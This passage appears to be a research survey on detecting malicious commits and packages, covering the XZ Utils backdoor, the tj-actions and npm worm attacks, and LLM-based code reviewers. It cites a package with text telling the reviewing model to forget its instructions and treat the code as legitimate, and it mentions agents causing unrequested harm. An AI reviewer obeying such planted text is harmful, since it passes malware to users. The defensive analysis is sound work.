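*Unsupervised Detection of Anomalous Commits in Software Repositories* (Soveizi, Candeias and colleagues, 2025) compared three general-purpose methods on five open-source projects. Isolation Forest did best. It builds 50 to 200 random trees, each by repeatedly picking a measurement and a value at random and splitting the commits at that value until each commit is alone. Unusual commits tend to end up alone after few splits, so the method treats a commit as an anomaly if its average number of splits across the trees is low.

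This suits commit sizes, as the earlier example of ten commits that changed 2, 3, 5, 5, 8, 10, 12, 20, 35 and 900 lines shows. A random cut between 2 and 900 falls above 35 about 96% of the time, which isolates the largest commit. If the developer then makes a 600-line commit, which the rule based on two standard deviations would have missed, two cuts isolate it about 94% of the time.

Soveizi and colleagues used 17 measurements, mostly of lines and files, and set each method to flag 1% of commits. The table gives Isolation Forest's best F1 score in each project across all the settings they tried.

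| Project | Commits | Approximate number flagged | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d3 | 321 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Tfjs | 3,454 | 35 | 0.74 |
| Redis | 4,012 | 40 | 0.75 |
| Cassandra | 5,214 | 52 | 0.88 |
| Airflow | 17,691 | 177 | 0.62 |

The perfect score in d3 is based on about three commits. Local Outlier Factor, which compares the density of commits around a given commit with the density around its neighbours, scored 0.00 on the same project.

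### Correct according to whom?

Calculating an F1 score requires a list of commits known to be anomalous, and Soveizi and colleagues don't say where theirs came from. They present their method as a response to the lack of such lists. They surveyed 15 professionals about which measurements point to an anomaly, but report no labelling of individual commits. Fourteen of the 15 chose the number of changed lines, and 12 chose the number of files. If the reference labels came from the same measurements, for instance through a size threshold, a high F1 would show only that two ways of finding large commits give similar results.

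The measured performance of Isolation Forest depends heavily on how abnormal commits are labeled. Soveizi and colleagues report AUCs of at least 0.99 in all five projects. Ganz and colleagues report an AUC of 0.49 on their artificial forgeries, which is no better than chance. The two teams also used different measurements, but the most likely reason for the gap is that Isolation Forest is good at finding extreme values, and a forgery with the wrong author or message is an ordinary size and need not have any.

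*Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) handles labels more openly. Its detector measures how much each commit changes the total entropy of the project's files, roughly the amount of information in them, and flags outliers relative to earlier commits, giving older commits less weight. The researchers had people classify events and measured how well the raters agreed before and after discussing their differences. They also used stricter and looser definitions of an unusual change, so readers can at least see which definition a result depends on. The loosest included moving a dependency to a separate repository, which may not change the program's behaviour.

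### Comparing a patch with its author's earlier work

Ravich and Fire ask whether the person named on a commit wrote it, a narrower question that is easier to label. They trained a language model on 278,027 Linux kernel commits by 3,131 developers to place commits by the same person close together. On pairs of commits by developers not seen in training, the model distinguished same-author pairs from different-author pairs with an AUC of 0.93. Using only the commit messages gave almost the same result, and using only the code gave 0.91.

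The detector measures how much a new commit differs from recent ones under the same author's name. It relies on the message for small changes, on the code for large ones, and on both equally for those in between. In a test with the wrong author on 10% of commits, the version that used only messages caught 77% of the swaps with a false-positive rate of 1%.

They then ranked 26,680 PHP commits by members of the project's GitHub organisation. The first forged commit came after 248 harmless ones, and the second after 26 more, so a reviewer would have reached both within about 1% of the list. When the ranking used only the code, 11,700 harmless commits came before the first forgery. Ganz and colleagues' model flagged about 8% of the harmless commits in its one-month sample of PHP, though the two samples are too different for an exact comparison.

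A second test used a 2026 campaign called ForceMemo, in which attackers with stolen credentials rewrote existing commits in hundreds of Python repositories and kept the victims' names and the original dates. In a typical repository, only one harmless commit ranked above the forged one, though in the worst case 126 did. Ravich and Fire could score only 28 of the 62 known forgeries because the other victims had made too few commits for comparison.

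Ravich and Fire did not test an attacker who copies the victim's style, which is easy for commit messages because past ones are public. Some of the commits may contain text or code written with AI tools, and they do not know how this affected the results. More fundamentally, checking authorship does not protect against someone who plants a backdoor under their own name, as happened at minimap and colors.js.

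For that threat, researchers have begun to examine a contributor's whole record instead of single commits. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) proposes looking for people who merge their own pull requests without review despite little involvement in a project, and for people who have made an unusually large share of its commits for their time there. It bases these criteria on the contributor suspected of planting the backdoor discovered in March 2024 in XZ Utils, a compression library. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) reports that the same contributor committed at unusual times, changed unusual amounts of code and gained influence over time.

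Both started from a known attacker and looked back for what stood out, which makes it easy to find something. *Git2KG* (2026), which maps the same project's history as a graph that changes over time, shows intense commit activity in February 2024, the month before the backdoor was discovered. The paper cautions that this activity may be unrelated to the backdoor, because the project had releases planned for that month.

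## Attacks that commit history did not give away, 2021 to 2026

Anomaly detectors can only find attackers who deviate from some norm. The attack on XZ Utils, which is found on most Linux systems, is the best-documented reason to doubt that attackers will. Three later attacks raise different problems: a forged author, packages published without any commit, and false dates. None of the four is in the test sets of Gonzalez and colleagues or Ganz and colleagues, and nobody appears to have published results from running either detector on them, so any claim about what the detectors would have flagged is an inference from how they work.

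### Two years of ordinary commits

According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent their first patch to the XZ mailing list in October 2021. It added a harmless settings file for text editors, and more harmless patches followed. From April 2022, accounts that were probably fake complained on the list that the maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow and should hand the project over to someone else. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could merge commits directly.

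The backdoor arrived on 23 February 2024, hidden in two compressed test files, and Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 the next day. Anyone with a particular key could use the backdoor to run commands on an affected server through SSH, the standard program for remote login. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor on 28 March after noticing that SSH logins were using too much processor time.

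In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) count only eight malicious commits, all from 2024. Jia Tan made about 450 commits to the project, so fewer than 2% were malicious. Most of the lines that Jia Tan changed were in documentation and translations. Przymus and Durieux conclude that behaviour which looks suspicious in hindsight is often indistinguishable from that of a keen, skilled contributor.

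From January 2022 to June 2024, Jia Tan changed an average of 131.5 lines per file and Collin 46.6, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*. The largest changes came around the time of the backdoor. But Jia Tan's standard deviation was 492 lines, so a rule that flags changes more than two standard deviations above the average would catch only those of more than about 1,116 lines to a file. The backdoor was in binary files, for which Git gives no line counts.

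Jia Tan's malicious commits came at unusual hours. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, reports that those of 23–26 February and 8–9 March fell outside the account's earlier working times. On a security mailing list, Bachmeyer (2024) calculated that about 91% of the account's commits before 2024 fell between 12:00 and 17:00 UTC. A detector with that baseline would probably have flagged the backdoor, but also about one in eleven harmless commits. Bachmeyer hoped to use the pattern to find related accounts, but thought it was probably a weak indicator.

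**Time zone.** The documentation of Defected, a tool that counts changes in an author's time zone, includes a run on the XZ history. The tool flagged Collin for 36 changes, Jia Tan for 14, and a third contributor, who had made only nine commits, for four. Its developers treat Collin as a false alarm, partly because he created the project. They consider Jia Tan's changes more suspicious because one switch from +0300 to +0800 took only 71 minutes, too little time to fly from Europe to Asia.

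In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (2024), Alejandro Colomar also counted the time zones, but then called the odd ones "a red herring". One commit he checked names Collin as author and Jia Tan as committer, with the same time and zone in both fields, so the zone was probably Collin's. If Colomar is right, Defected flagged the attacker by accident.

The contributor's record gave a better signal. For *Beneath the Mask*, Ruby Nealon ran two searches over XZ and 19 similar projects. One was for unreviewed merges in the two years after a person's first commit. The other was for people who had written more than 5% of a project's commits while present for less than 20% of its history. After some narrowing, each search returned Jia Tan and three harmless contributors.

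Jia Tan's first unreviewed merge was in December 2022, 14 months before the backdoor, so the first search could have given an early warning. But that search matched 40 people until Nealon narrowed it, already knowing that it had to catch Jia Tan. A maintainer who followed up the warning in 2022 would also have found only a year of useful work.

The Anomalicious rules would probably have missed the backdoor commit. Jia Tan had a three-year-old account and hundreds of commits, so the tool would almost certainly have rated the author as trusted. The new test files might have broken the rule on unfamiliar files and perhaps the one on the number of files, but at the threshold of 0.5, a commit must break three or four rules to be flagged. Compressed test files are also a normal addition to a compression library.

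Another malicious change in late February used a typo in a test program, run during the build, to disable support for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do. The change was too small to stand out by size, and editing that file was not unusual for Jia Tan, who had maintained the build system since 2023.

### The file that was missing from the repository

The test files did nothing by themselves. An altered script, `build-to-host.m4`, extracted the code hidden in them when a Linux distribution built the package. Jia Tan never committed this script and included it only in the archive published with the release. A commit detector could therefore scan the project's entire history, including the code, without encountering the script.

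Comparing the release with the repository would have revealed it. *PyRadar* (2024) describes how to do this for Python packages by computing a checksum for every file in both places, then listing the files that appear only in the release. Researchers call these phantom files.

Most phantom files are harmless. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022) found that 89.4% of those in npm updates were JavaScript files, which a build tool may have generated from another language. The XZ script would also have been listed among other `.m4` files that the release process legitimately adds. A reviewer would have had to compare it with the standard copy to see that someone had changed it.

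Some distributions stopped using the archive in response. Arch Linux switched to building XZ from the Git repository on 28 March 2024, and the operating system Haiku did much the same two days later. This disables the XZ backdoor because Jia Tan kept the script out of the repository, and the code in the test files stays dormant without it. Building from the repository would not stop an attacker who committed all of the malicious code.

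*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) monitors the build instead. Its tool, Foreman, lets a project declare which files each phase of the build may read. The researchers barred the compile phase from reading the test directory, then built the compromised version of XZ. Foreman issued two warnings, one for each file containing hidden code. The restriction is reasonable for many projects, but the researchers chose it after the attack, and one case can't show how many false alarms such restrictions would cause elsewhere.

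Other tools examine the finished release. Lily, the backdoor detector from *Not In My Git Yard*, finds 83% of backdoors in releases. Its false-alarm rate is 4.3% for releases and 0.2% for commits, but checking releases can still produce fewer false alarms in total because a project makes many commits for each release. With 100 commits per release, checking every commit would produce a false alarm about once every five releases, while checking only the releases would produce one about once every 23 releases.

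*Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) compares compiled programs instead of source code. GPT-5 correctly marked the change in XZ as malicious, but the smaller GPT-5 mini labeled it benign when it relied on its own summaries.

### A forged bot at tj-actions

In March 2025 an attacker used a false identity to reach thousands of projects at once. GitHub Actions are small programs that run automatically while a project is built or tested. One of them, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files that a pull request changes, and more than 23,000 repositories used it. Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack* reports that the action began to leak passwords and keys into build logs at about 16:00 UTC on 14 March. Anyone could read those logs if the repository was public.

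The attacker had obtained a token with write access to the repository. The US cybersecurity agency CISA says in its alert *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) that an earlier compromise of another GitHub Action may have made this possible.

The attacker created a malicious commit that named renovate[bot], a program that updates dependencies, as its author. The attacker then moved the project's tags, which are names such as v45 that point to particular commits. All the tags from v1 to v45.0.7 ended up pointing to the malicious commit (GitHub Advisory Database, 2025), so projects that used the tag for an old, safe version got the malicious code instead.

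Accounts differ on whether the commit was merged into a branch. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that it entered through a genuine Renovate pull request that merged automatically. Renovate's maintainer disagrees in the online discussion *Tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action Compromised*, where a comment written partly from memory says the commit was not on any branch. If the maintainer is right, a detector that reads only a project's branches would never have examined the commit.

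The signature was the most useful signal in the commit itself. The real bot signs its commits, whereas GitHub marked the forged one as "Unverified". Renovate's maintainer said that most people don't look at that label. A profile of the files the bot usually changes would probably have helped too, because Renovate mostly updates version numbers and this commit contained new code. Any measure of author experience would have made the commit look safer, because it carried the bot's name.

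The clearest sign was that many old tags suddenly pointed to one commit, but neither Anomalicious nor the graph model uses tags. StepSecurity, a company that sells build security, found the attack the same day with Harden-Runner, which monitors build jobs while they run.

### Packages published without a commit

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud infected packages on npm. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm collected the developer's credentials and used them to publish infected versions of other packages. Krebs on Security (2025) counted at least 187 infected packages on 16 September. A week later, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) put the number above 500.

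A publisher can upload a package to npm without committing anything to the package's repository. A detector that reads commit history has no commit to score when an infected version is published this way.

The worm did leave other traces on GitHub. It created public repositories for the stolen secrets and, where it found a suitable token, added automated build instructions to existing projects. An alert on a developer's first change to build files could have caught some of these additions, but only after the worm had taken that developer's credentials.

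The speed of publication is a better signal. In May 2026 a related campaign, Mini Shai-Hulud, hit packages for drawing charts and graphs. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (2026) describes 637 infected versions published across 317 packages in 22 minutes, or about 29 a minute. A registry could flag that pace without reading any code, but large projects also publish many packages at once.

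All but seven of the 637 versions also fetched a second copy of the malware through "imposter commits" in a genuine repository. GitHub displays such commits under the repository's address even though they aren't on any of its branches, so a maintainer who reviewed every change to the main branch would not have seen them.

After Shai-Hulud, npm tightened its publishing rules, including by requiring two-factor authentication to publish from a developer's machine, according to TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm*. Worms continued to spread. In August 2026, Muncaster (2026) reported a new one in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, and TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gave a much higher count the same day.

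### False dates and false authors in 2026

IronWorm is the most useful attack of 2026 for studying commit metadata, although ChainDrop affected far more packages. SC Media's *IronWorm malware, similar to Shai-Hulud, hits 57 projects across 9 organizations* summarises an investigation by the security company JFrog. The attacker used a compromised GitHub account, ocrybit, to make 57 malicious commits to projects related to the Arweave blockchain.

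Several of these commits carried the date of the repository's last legitimate commit, which made them look old. Some named Anthropic's language model Claude as their author and were backdated by up to 13 years. Others named Renovate or Dependabot, programs that update dependencies. GitHub's logs showed that ocrybit had pushed the commits attributed to Claude.

A simple rule would catch a commit attributed to Claude and dated 2013, since Anthropic released the first Claude in 2023. A commit with the same date as the previous commit is harder to catch, because its own fields may not contradict each other. A tool that sorts commits by date could place it among changes people had already reviewed. A tool that keeps a profile of each author would compare it with the bot's history instead of ocrybit's.

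Comparing a commit's date with its push time, which appears only in GitHub's records, would expose both kinds of false date. By late 2026, no one appears to have published results from running a detector on the 57 commits.

IronWorm also shows a limit of detecting attacks by comparing a release with its repository. It used Trusted Publishing, which lets an approved automated build publish to npm without a stored password or token. If the repository already contains the malicious code when the build starts, the release will match the repository.

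Other attackers also changed repositories directly in 2026. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes a worm that adds a malicious package to a victim's projects and pushes the change from the victim's account. Anomalicious would count a change to `package.json` as touching a sensitive file, as it did with event-stream, but routine dependency updates change that file too.

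These campaigns could ease the shortage of malicious commits for testing. The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026) reports on one campaign with about 500 times as many infected repositories as Gonzalez and colleagues had. But detecting thousands of near-identical changes would be weak evidence that a detector can find a different attack, and the 13 Octopus Scanner infections already had this problem.

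### What four countermeasures cover

Nobody has tested the same countermeasures on all four attacks. The table gives their likely effect, inferred from the public accounts.

| Countermeasure | XZ Utils | tj-actions | Shai-Hulud | IronWorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require signed commits | No help | Exposes the forged author, but not the moved tags | No help with packages published directly | Exposes the false authors, unless the attacker has their keys |
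| Compare release with repository | Finds the altered script, but not the test files | Little help, because projects run the code from the repository | Finds the added code | Little help if the build used the infected repository |
| Monitor package updates | Possible, but nobody raised a public alarm for 34 days | Would need to track tags as well | Finds sudden bursts and known malware | Can find the malicious versions |
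| Alert on first changes to build files | No help, because Jia Tan had changed them before | Depends on the files watched | Helps only where the worm changed a repository | Depends on the files changed |

Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) note in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* that the XZ archives with the altered script came with signature files, so signing would not have exposed Jia Tan. They also propose a public log of every release, so that owners can spot versions they did not publish. That would help the victims of a worm, but an authorised maintainer released XZ 5.6.0.

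Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that contributors cannot build a reputation on easy, automated work. They also propose signing these changes. Signatures are necessary because, as IronWorm shows, an attacker can otherwise write the name of a trusted tool in the author field.

Monitoring package updates can catch harmful code that bypasses the repository, but only after the update is published. Even a quick alarm can come too late for people who install updates automatically. If the code is a worm, each of those installations can give the attacker credentials for more packages.

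Alerts on first changes to build files work best against a newcomer or an intruder who edits something unfamiliar. They also fire when a trusted developer makes such a change for legitimate reasons, as the flagged commits in Angular.js showed. In XZ, an alert on Jia Tan's first change to the build system would have come long before the attack. That change was probably harmless, so the maintainer would have had good reason to dismiss the alert.

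## Language models that read the change itself, 2023 to 2026

When a commit's metadata looks ordinary, as it did for most of Jia Tan's commits, finding any harm requires reading the change itself. Since 2023, researchers and security companies have been trying large language models for this task. A model can process a diff with its commit message and the surrounding code, then state in plain language whether the change is malicious. Most published tests use whole packages rather than single commits because few malicious commits are available.

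Programs that scan code for dangerous patterns are much older, but they have trouble distinguishing what code can do from what it is for. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a JavaScript function that starts another program. Build scripts need it, and so does malware that gives an attacker control of the machine. One scanner in the paper's tests flagged any package that used such functions. It caught 98.69% of the malicious packages, but also flagged 6,234 of the 7,288 harmless ones. A language model might do better by comparing what the code does with what the package is supposed to do.

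In one of the first attempts, Plate (2023), writing for the security company Endor Labs, ran 1,800 classifications with GPT-3.5 and found both false positives and false negatives. He concluded that the model could help human reviewers but not replace them.

### From a diff to a verdict

SocketAI, which Zahan, Burckhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages*, describe in detail, is a typical pipeline:

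1. **Select the context.** The tool sends the model one file at a time. Later tools send a diff instead, sometimes with facts about the author and the repository.
2. **Ask for a verdict with reasons.** The prompt defines malware and tells the model to list where the code takes in data, where it sends data and how the two connect. The model then scores the file from 0 to 1 for malware and, separately, for security risk.
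3. **Check the answer.** GPT-4 writes three reports on each file, then three critiques of those reports, and finally one report based on the best critique. GPT-3.5, which is cheaper, writes five at each of the first two steps.
4. **Combine the files.** The package gets the verdict of its worst file.
5. **Apply a threshold.** The tool flags a package if any file has a malware score above 0.5.
6. **Pass it to a person**, who reads the final report and decides.

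One malicious package contained a short script that collected the computer's name, the user's name and a list of files, encoded them and sent them to a remote server. GPT-4's report traced each item from the command that collected it to the command that sent it, and gave a malware score of 1. A reviewer can check such a report against the code in a minute or two, whereas Anomalicious's reports often left a commit's purpose unclear.

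The score doesn't always match the reasons. For another malicious package, GPT-4's report described code that collected sensitive user information and sent it elsewhere, but gave the package a score of 0.4, so the tool didn't flag it. The repeated reports in step 3 were supposed to correct such errors, but they were often nearly identical and repeated the same mistake.

### Malicious packages as a first test

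Zahan and colleagues tested SocketAI on 2,180 real malicious packages and 2,935 "neutral" ones, in which nobody had found malware. GPT-4 raised three false alarms and missed 90 malicious packages. GPT-3.5 missed only 52 but raised 195 false alarms, many of them on files with almost no content. It flagged one file containing only the words "place holder" as probably gathering system information and sending it to a server. CodeQL, a conventional code scanner, missed 60 packages and raised 684 false alarms.

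These results probably overstate the models' accuracy. The sample favoured small packages (up to about 25 files), and most of the attacks were simple. Some of the packages were older than the models' training data. Zahan and colleagues report that the models could also distinguish malicious from neutral packages among newer ones, but can't rule out that the models had seen articles about some of the attacks. Socket, which uses the tool commercially, partly funded the study and employs three of its five authors.

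Guo and colleagues later rebuilt SocketAI from the published prompts and ran it on 6,420 malicious packages and 7,288 popular harmless ones. It found 44.41% of the malicious packages. They attribute the misses to the critique step, in which the model must challenge its earlier findings of suspicious code, along with cautious scores and a limit of 20 files per package. But the original test also included the critique step and had a detection rate of 96%, so that step can't be the whole explanation. The rebuilt version used a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, and the original test had no file limit.

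IntelGuard found 93.82% with the same small model. Before asking the model for a verdict, it looks up similar cases in a knowledge base drawn from more than 8,000 reports on past attacks, so the model compares the code with known malware instead of judging the code on its own. If some of those reports describe packages in the test, IntelGuard had an advantage that it would not have against a new kind of attack.

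*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) reports that models caught most malicious packages but often flagged safe ones. Average F1 scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99 across models. A result for one model and prompt is therefore weak evidence of how another combination will perform, even when both share a tool name.

### From whole packages to updates

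An update is closer to a commit than a whole package is, though it may bundle many commits and include files that were never committed. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, Wyss, Tassio and colleagues compared each new version of a package with the previous one. Their program first rewrites the JavaScript in a standard form, which removes comments and makes variable names uniform. It then deletes code that appears in both versions, even if it has moved, and takes the diff of what remains. This shrank the input by an average of 95.4% compared with whole packages. The diff goes to a language model, which can respond in any form, and a small trained classifier converts the response into a yes or no.

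They tested this on the latest updates of 1,000 heavily used packages and 1,000 random ones, assuming all of them were harmless. GPT-4o flagged 8 of the 2,000, GPT-4-Turbo 16 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 75. Seven of the 8 updates GPT-4o flagged were from random packages, so false alarms may be more common in obscure projects than tests on popular software suggest.

All three models flagged all 209 malicious samples, but this is weaker evidence than the number suggests. Only 46 samples were real malicious updates. The other 163 were copies of well-known packages with malware added, and they appear to come from a single campaign that installed similar cryptocurrency miners. Wyss and colleagues also used all 46 real updates to train the classifier that interprets the models' answers, which makes those answers easier to interpret correctly but doesn't change them. The attacks were historical, so the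 models' training data may have included accounts of them. Standardising the code makes it harder to recognise but doesn't remove that risk.

Wyss and colleagues cite an estimate that npm receives about 15 updates a minute, or 21,600 a day. At GPT-4o's false-positive rate of 0.4%, that volume would produce about 86 false alarms a day, which would take about 14 hours to read at ten minutes each.

### Pull requests inside one company

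The best-documented system for checking pull requests is Datadog's BewAIre. Datadog sells monitoring and security software, and all the figures for BewAIre are its own. In *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues report that the tool checks nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. They tested it on real attacks, attacks made up by staff and language models, and harmless pull requests from Datadog's repositories. Some of those repositories are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

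Early versions of Datadog's tool had a false-positive rate of over 10%, which would mean more than 1,000 false alarms a week at the company's volume. Six months of work on the prompts, the data and a list of harmless patterns to ignore cut the rate to 0.03%, or about three a week. The published test set is too small to establish this figure by itself, since it contained only "hundreds of PRs" and one false alarm among 999 would be 0.1%. Datadog's security staff also checked every alert for months, which could support such a low rate but wouldn't reveal attacks the tool missed.

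Lamb and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of more than 93.5% but no overall detection rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless changes that the tool does not flag. If that share was 99.97%, the detection rate was at least 2 × 93.5 − 99.97, or about 87%. They also report that the tool detected every malicious commit linked to known npm compromises in a Datadog collection. Those cases were public, so a model's training data may have included reports of them.

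A second Datadog post, *From single pull requests to full software packages*, by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, describes a two-stage version. A cheap model reads every diff, and a stronger model investigates only the flagged ones. The stronger model can look up earlier commits, the author's account and the packages that the change adds. It can also check whether someone made a suspicious commit and then reverted it, which would keep it out of the final diff. On 690 test diffs, the second stage cut false alarms from 17 to zero and raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86%.

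These percentages correspond to 18 errors and one error. Since there were no false alarms, the remaining error must be a missed attack. The second stage only checks changes that the first stage flags, so it can't catch attacks that the first stage misses. The absence of false alarms also doesn't rule out a small false-positive rate. A tool with a true rate of 0.4% would produce no false alarms on 690 harmless diffs about 6% of the time.

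In one case from the post, a pull request added a file whose name contained a hidden command to download and run a program. The first model recognised the command. The second also reported that the author's account was seven days old and had no followers. Anomalicious used similar metadata, but here it served as supporting evidence for something already found in the code.

The next table shows what each tool's precision would be if 1 item in 10,000 were malicious. The tests differ in content, so the rows are not a ranking.

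| Test | What the tool judged | Malicious share of test | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocketAI with GPT-4, by Zahan and colleagues | Packages | 43% | 96% | 0.10% | 9% |
| SocketAI rebuilt, by Guo and colleagues | Packages | 47% | 44% | 0.71% | 0.6% |
| IntelGuard, by Guo and colleagues | Packages | 47% | 94% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o, by Wyss and colleagues | Updates | 9% | 100% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
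| BewAIre, by Lamb and colleagues (vendor) | Pull requests | About 5% (inferred) | 87% or more (inferred) | 0.03% | 22% |

IntelGuard finds twice as many malicious packages as the rebuilt SocketAI, but its precision in the last column is no better because it also raises twice as many false alarms. BewAIre's higher precision depends almost entirely on the 0.03%, which no outside group has checked.

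### Whether the message matches the change

An attacker who describes a backdoor honestly in the commit message reveals it, so a false message is a possible warning sign. The first PHP backdoor was labeled as a typo fix. Ganz and colleagues' word vectors had been poor at detecting swapped messages, but a language model can compare the message with the diff directly.

*CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice when a commit message misdescribes the change, using 52,127 examples from 50 repositories. In 32,160 of them, the original message matched the change. In the other 19,967, Claude Sonnet 4 had rewritten the message to make it false, for example by naming the wrong component, turning "add" into "remove" or changing the stated purpose. The code itself contains no planted harm, so the test does not measure whether a model notices an attack.

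Zhang and colleagues write that models recognised mismatches (85.95% on average) better than honest messages (63.8%). Their own accuracy figures imply the reverse. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, has rates of 89.46% and 73.05% and an accuracy of 83.18%. If the higher rate belongs to the honest messages, accuracy comes to

(0.8946 × 32,160 + 0.7305 × 19,967) / 52,127 = 83.2%

whereas the other assignment gives 79.3%. The same check gives the same answer for all six models. The table uses the corrected reading.

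| Model | Mismatches detected | Honest messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 85% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 80% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73% | 11% |
| Qwen3-30B | 63% | 18% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 60% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 12% |

Asking Kimi-K2 to reason step by step raised its detection rate to 92%, but it then flagged 22% of the honest messages. False statements about a change's purpose were harder to detect than those about files or components. This is a problem for security because a message such as "fix typo" on a risky change misstates its purpose.

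False alarms would probably be more common in practice. Zhang and colleagues had Claude describe each original commit and discarded the 36% whose human-written messages differed from Claude's description. Real commit histories contain many vague messages like the discarded ones, and people and coding agents also misdescribe changes without meaning any harm. Even at a false alarm rate of 11%, a company with 10,000 honest pull requests a week would get about 1,100 false flags.

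A mismatch between a commit's message and its code is more useful alongside other evidence. When Lamb and colleagues ran BewAIre on a malicious commit from the tj-actions attack, its report cited a misleading message, a missing signature, and code that read secrets from the build machine's memory.

### Large diffs, divided attacks and plausible mistakes

A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. *MalTotal* (2026), which aims to scan millions of repositories, notes that a whole repository often exceeds this limit and costs a lot to process. Long inputs can also reduce accuracy even when they fit. Early versions of BewAIre were less accurate on large changes, so Datadog now splits these changes into pieces, preferably between files, and flags the pull request if any piece looks malicious. Splitting can separate code that collects passwords from code that sends them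 out, and each part may look harmless alone. SocketAI has the same weakness because it reads one file at a time.

Attackers can also spread an attack across several commits. In the event-stream attack, the commit that added the dependency contained no malware for a model to find. Practitioners quoted in *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* concluded that examining commits alone can't solve the problem, and one compared it to the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case.

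Cost has become less of an obstacle. Zahan and colleagues paid $2,014 to check 18,754 files with GPT-4, about 11 cents a file. Sending the model only the files that CodeQL had flagged would have cut this to $482, but would have missed any malware in files that CodeQL didn't flag. Doutre and colleagues estimate that checking a median-sized package costs 2.5 cents, assuming that the cheap first stage clears 95% of packages.

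A change can also include text addressed to the reviewing model, which can mislead it. Zahan and colleagues tested their models on one real package containing text that instructed the model to forget its instructions and treat the code as legitimate. The models still identified the threat, but a single case is weak evidence.

Deliberate harm that looks like an honest mistake is perhaps the hardest case to detect. SocketAI scores malware and security risk separately, and only the malware score can trigger a flag. A planted bug like the `wait4` backdoor, which used `=` in place of `==`, could get a high risk score but a low malware score, so the tool would treat it as an ordinary vulnerability. Lowering the threshold for security risk would also flag accidental vulnerabilities, which defect predictors already struggle to find.

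Running the changed program avoids the question of intent. Lily, the tool from *Not In My Git Yard*, feeds a program automatically generated inputs for ten minutes and records its system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or start another program. It raises an alarm if an input produces a combination of calls that is unusual for the new version and that the old version does not produce on the same input. Its 90% detection rate comes from a test on only 13 backdoored commits, some synthetic, and 432 safe ones. Lily also needs a test program to pass the generated inputs to the project's code, and many projects lack one. It would probably miss a flaw like Heartbleed, which leaks memory through an ordinary reply without unusual system calls.

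## What agent-written pull requests look like, 2025 and 2026

People wrote almost all the commits that researchers used to build and test the detectors described so far. Coding agents now submit code too. In July 2025, five of them opened about 13,000 pull requests in the better-known GitHub projects. Three studies from 2026 examined such pull requests for security weaknesses, inaccurate descriptions and signs of likely rejection. Evidence that agents sometimes cause harm without being asked comes from other sources, mainly security tests that went wrong.

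### How researchers recognise an agent's work

All three studies use AIDev, a collection of pull requests by OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIDev's creators found these pull requests by looking for the agents' bot accounts, labels that agent platforms attach to pull requests, and commit metadata that points to a non-human author. Other common signs of an agent are a co-author line in the commit message and a branch name that starts with the tool's name.

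A bot account is the most reliable of these traces, because opening a pull request from it requires a login. The others are mostly text that a submitter can type or delete. A developer can leave no trace by running an agent on their own machine, removing the co-author line and pushing under their own name. Commits can also be wrongly attributed to an agent, as when the IronWorm attacker named Claude as the author of malicious commits. Researchers can't tell from a dataset built on traces how many agent-written changes left none. The studies include only 459 pull requests from Claude Code, compared with 21,799 from Codex, and some of that gap may come from missing traces rather than lighter use.

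The full collection has 932,791 pull requests, but the studies draw on a subset of 33,596 from 2,807 repositories that at least 100 GitHub users have starred (bookmarked). Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests in this subset, and 27% came from a single repository, mochilang/mochi, while the median repository supplied two. The pull requests all date from before August 2025, so the models that wrote them are much older than those in the 2026 incidents described below.

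### Weaknesses in security-related changes

*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) covers 675 pull requests. The researchers found them by searching the subset for security terms and having a language model discard irrelevant matches. They then ran Semgrep, which searches code for known dangerous patterns, on each project before and after the change and counted only the new warnings.

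The agents intended these 675 changes as security work, but 104 (15.4%) introduced at least one new warning. Six types of warning make up about 80% of the 853 that Semgrep gave.

| Weakness | What can go wrong | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Inefficient regular expression (a text-search pattern) | Certain inputs keep the program busy for a very long time | 306 |
| Command injection | Text from a user runs as a system command | 110 |
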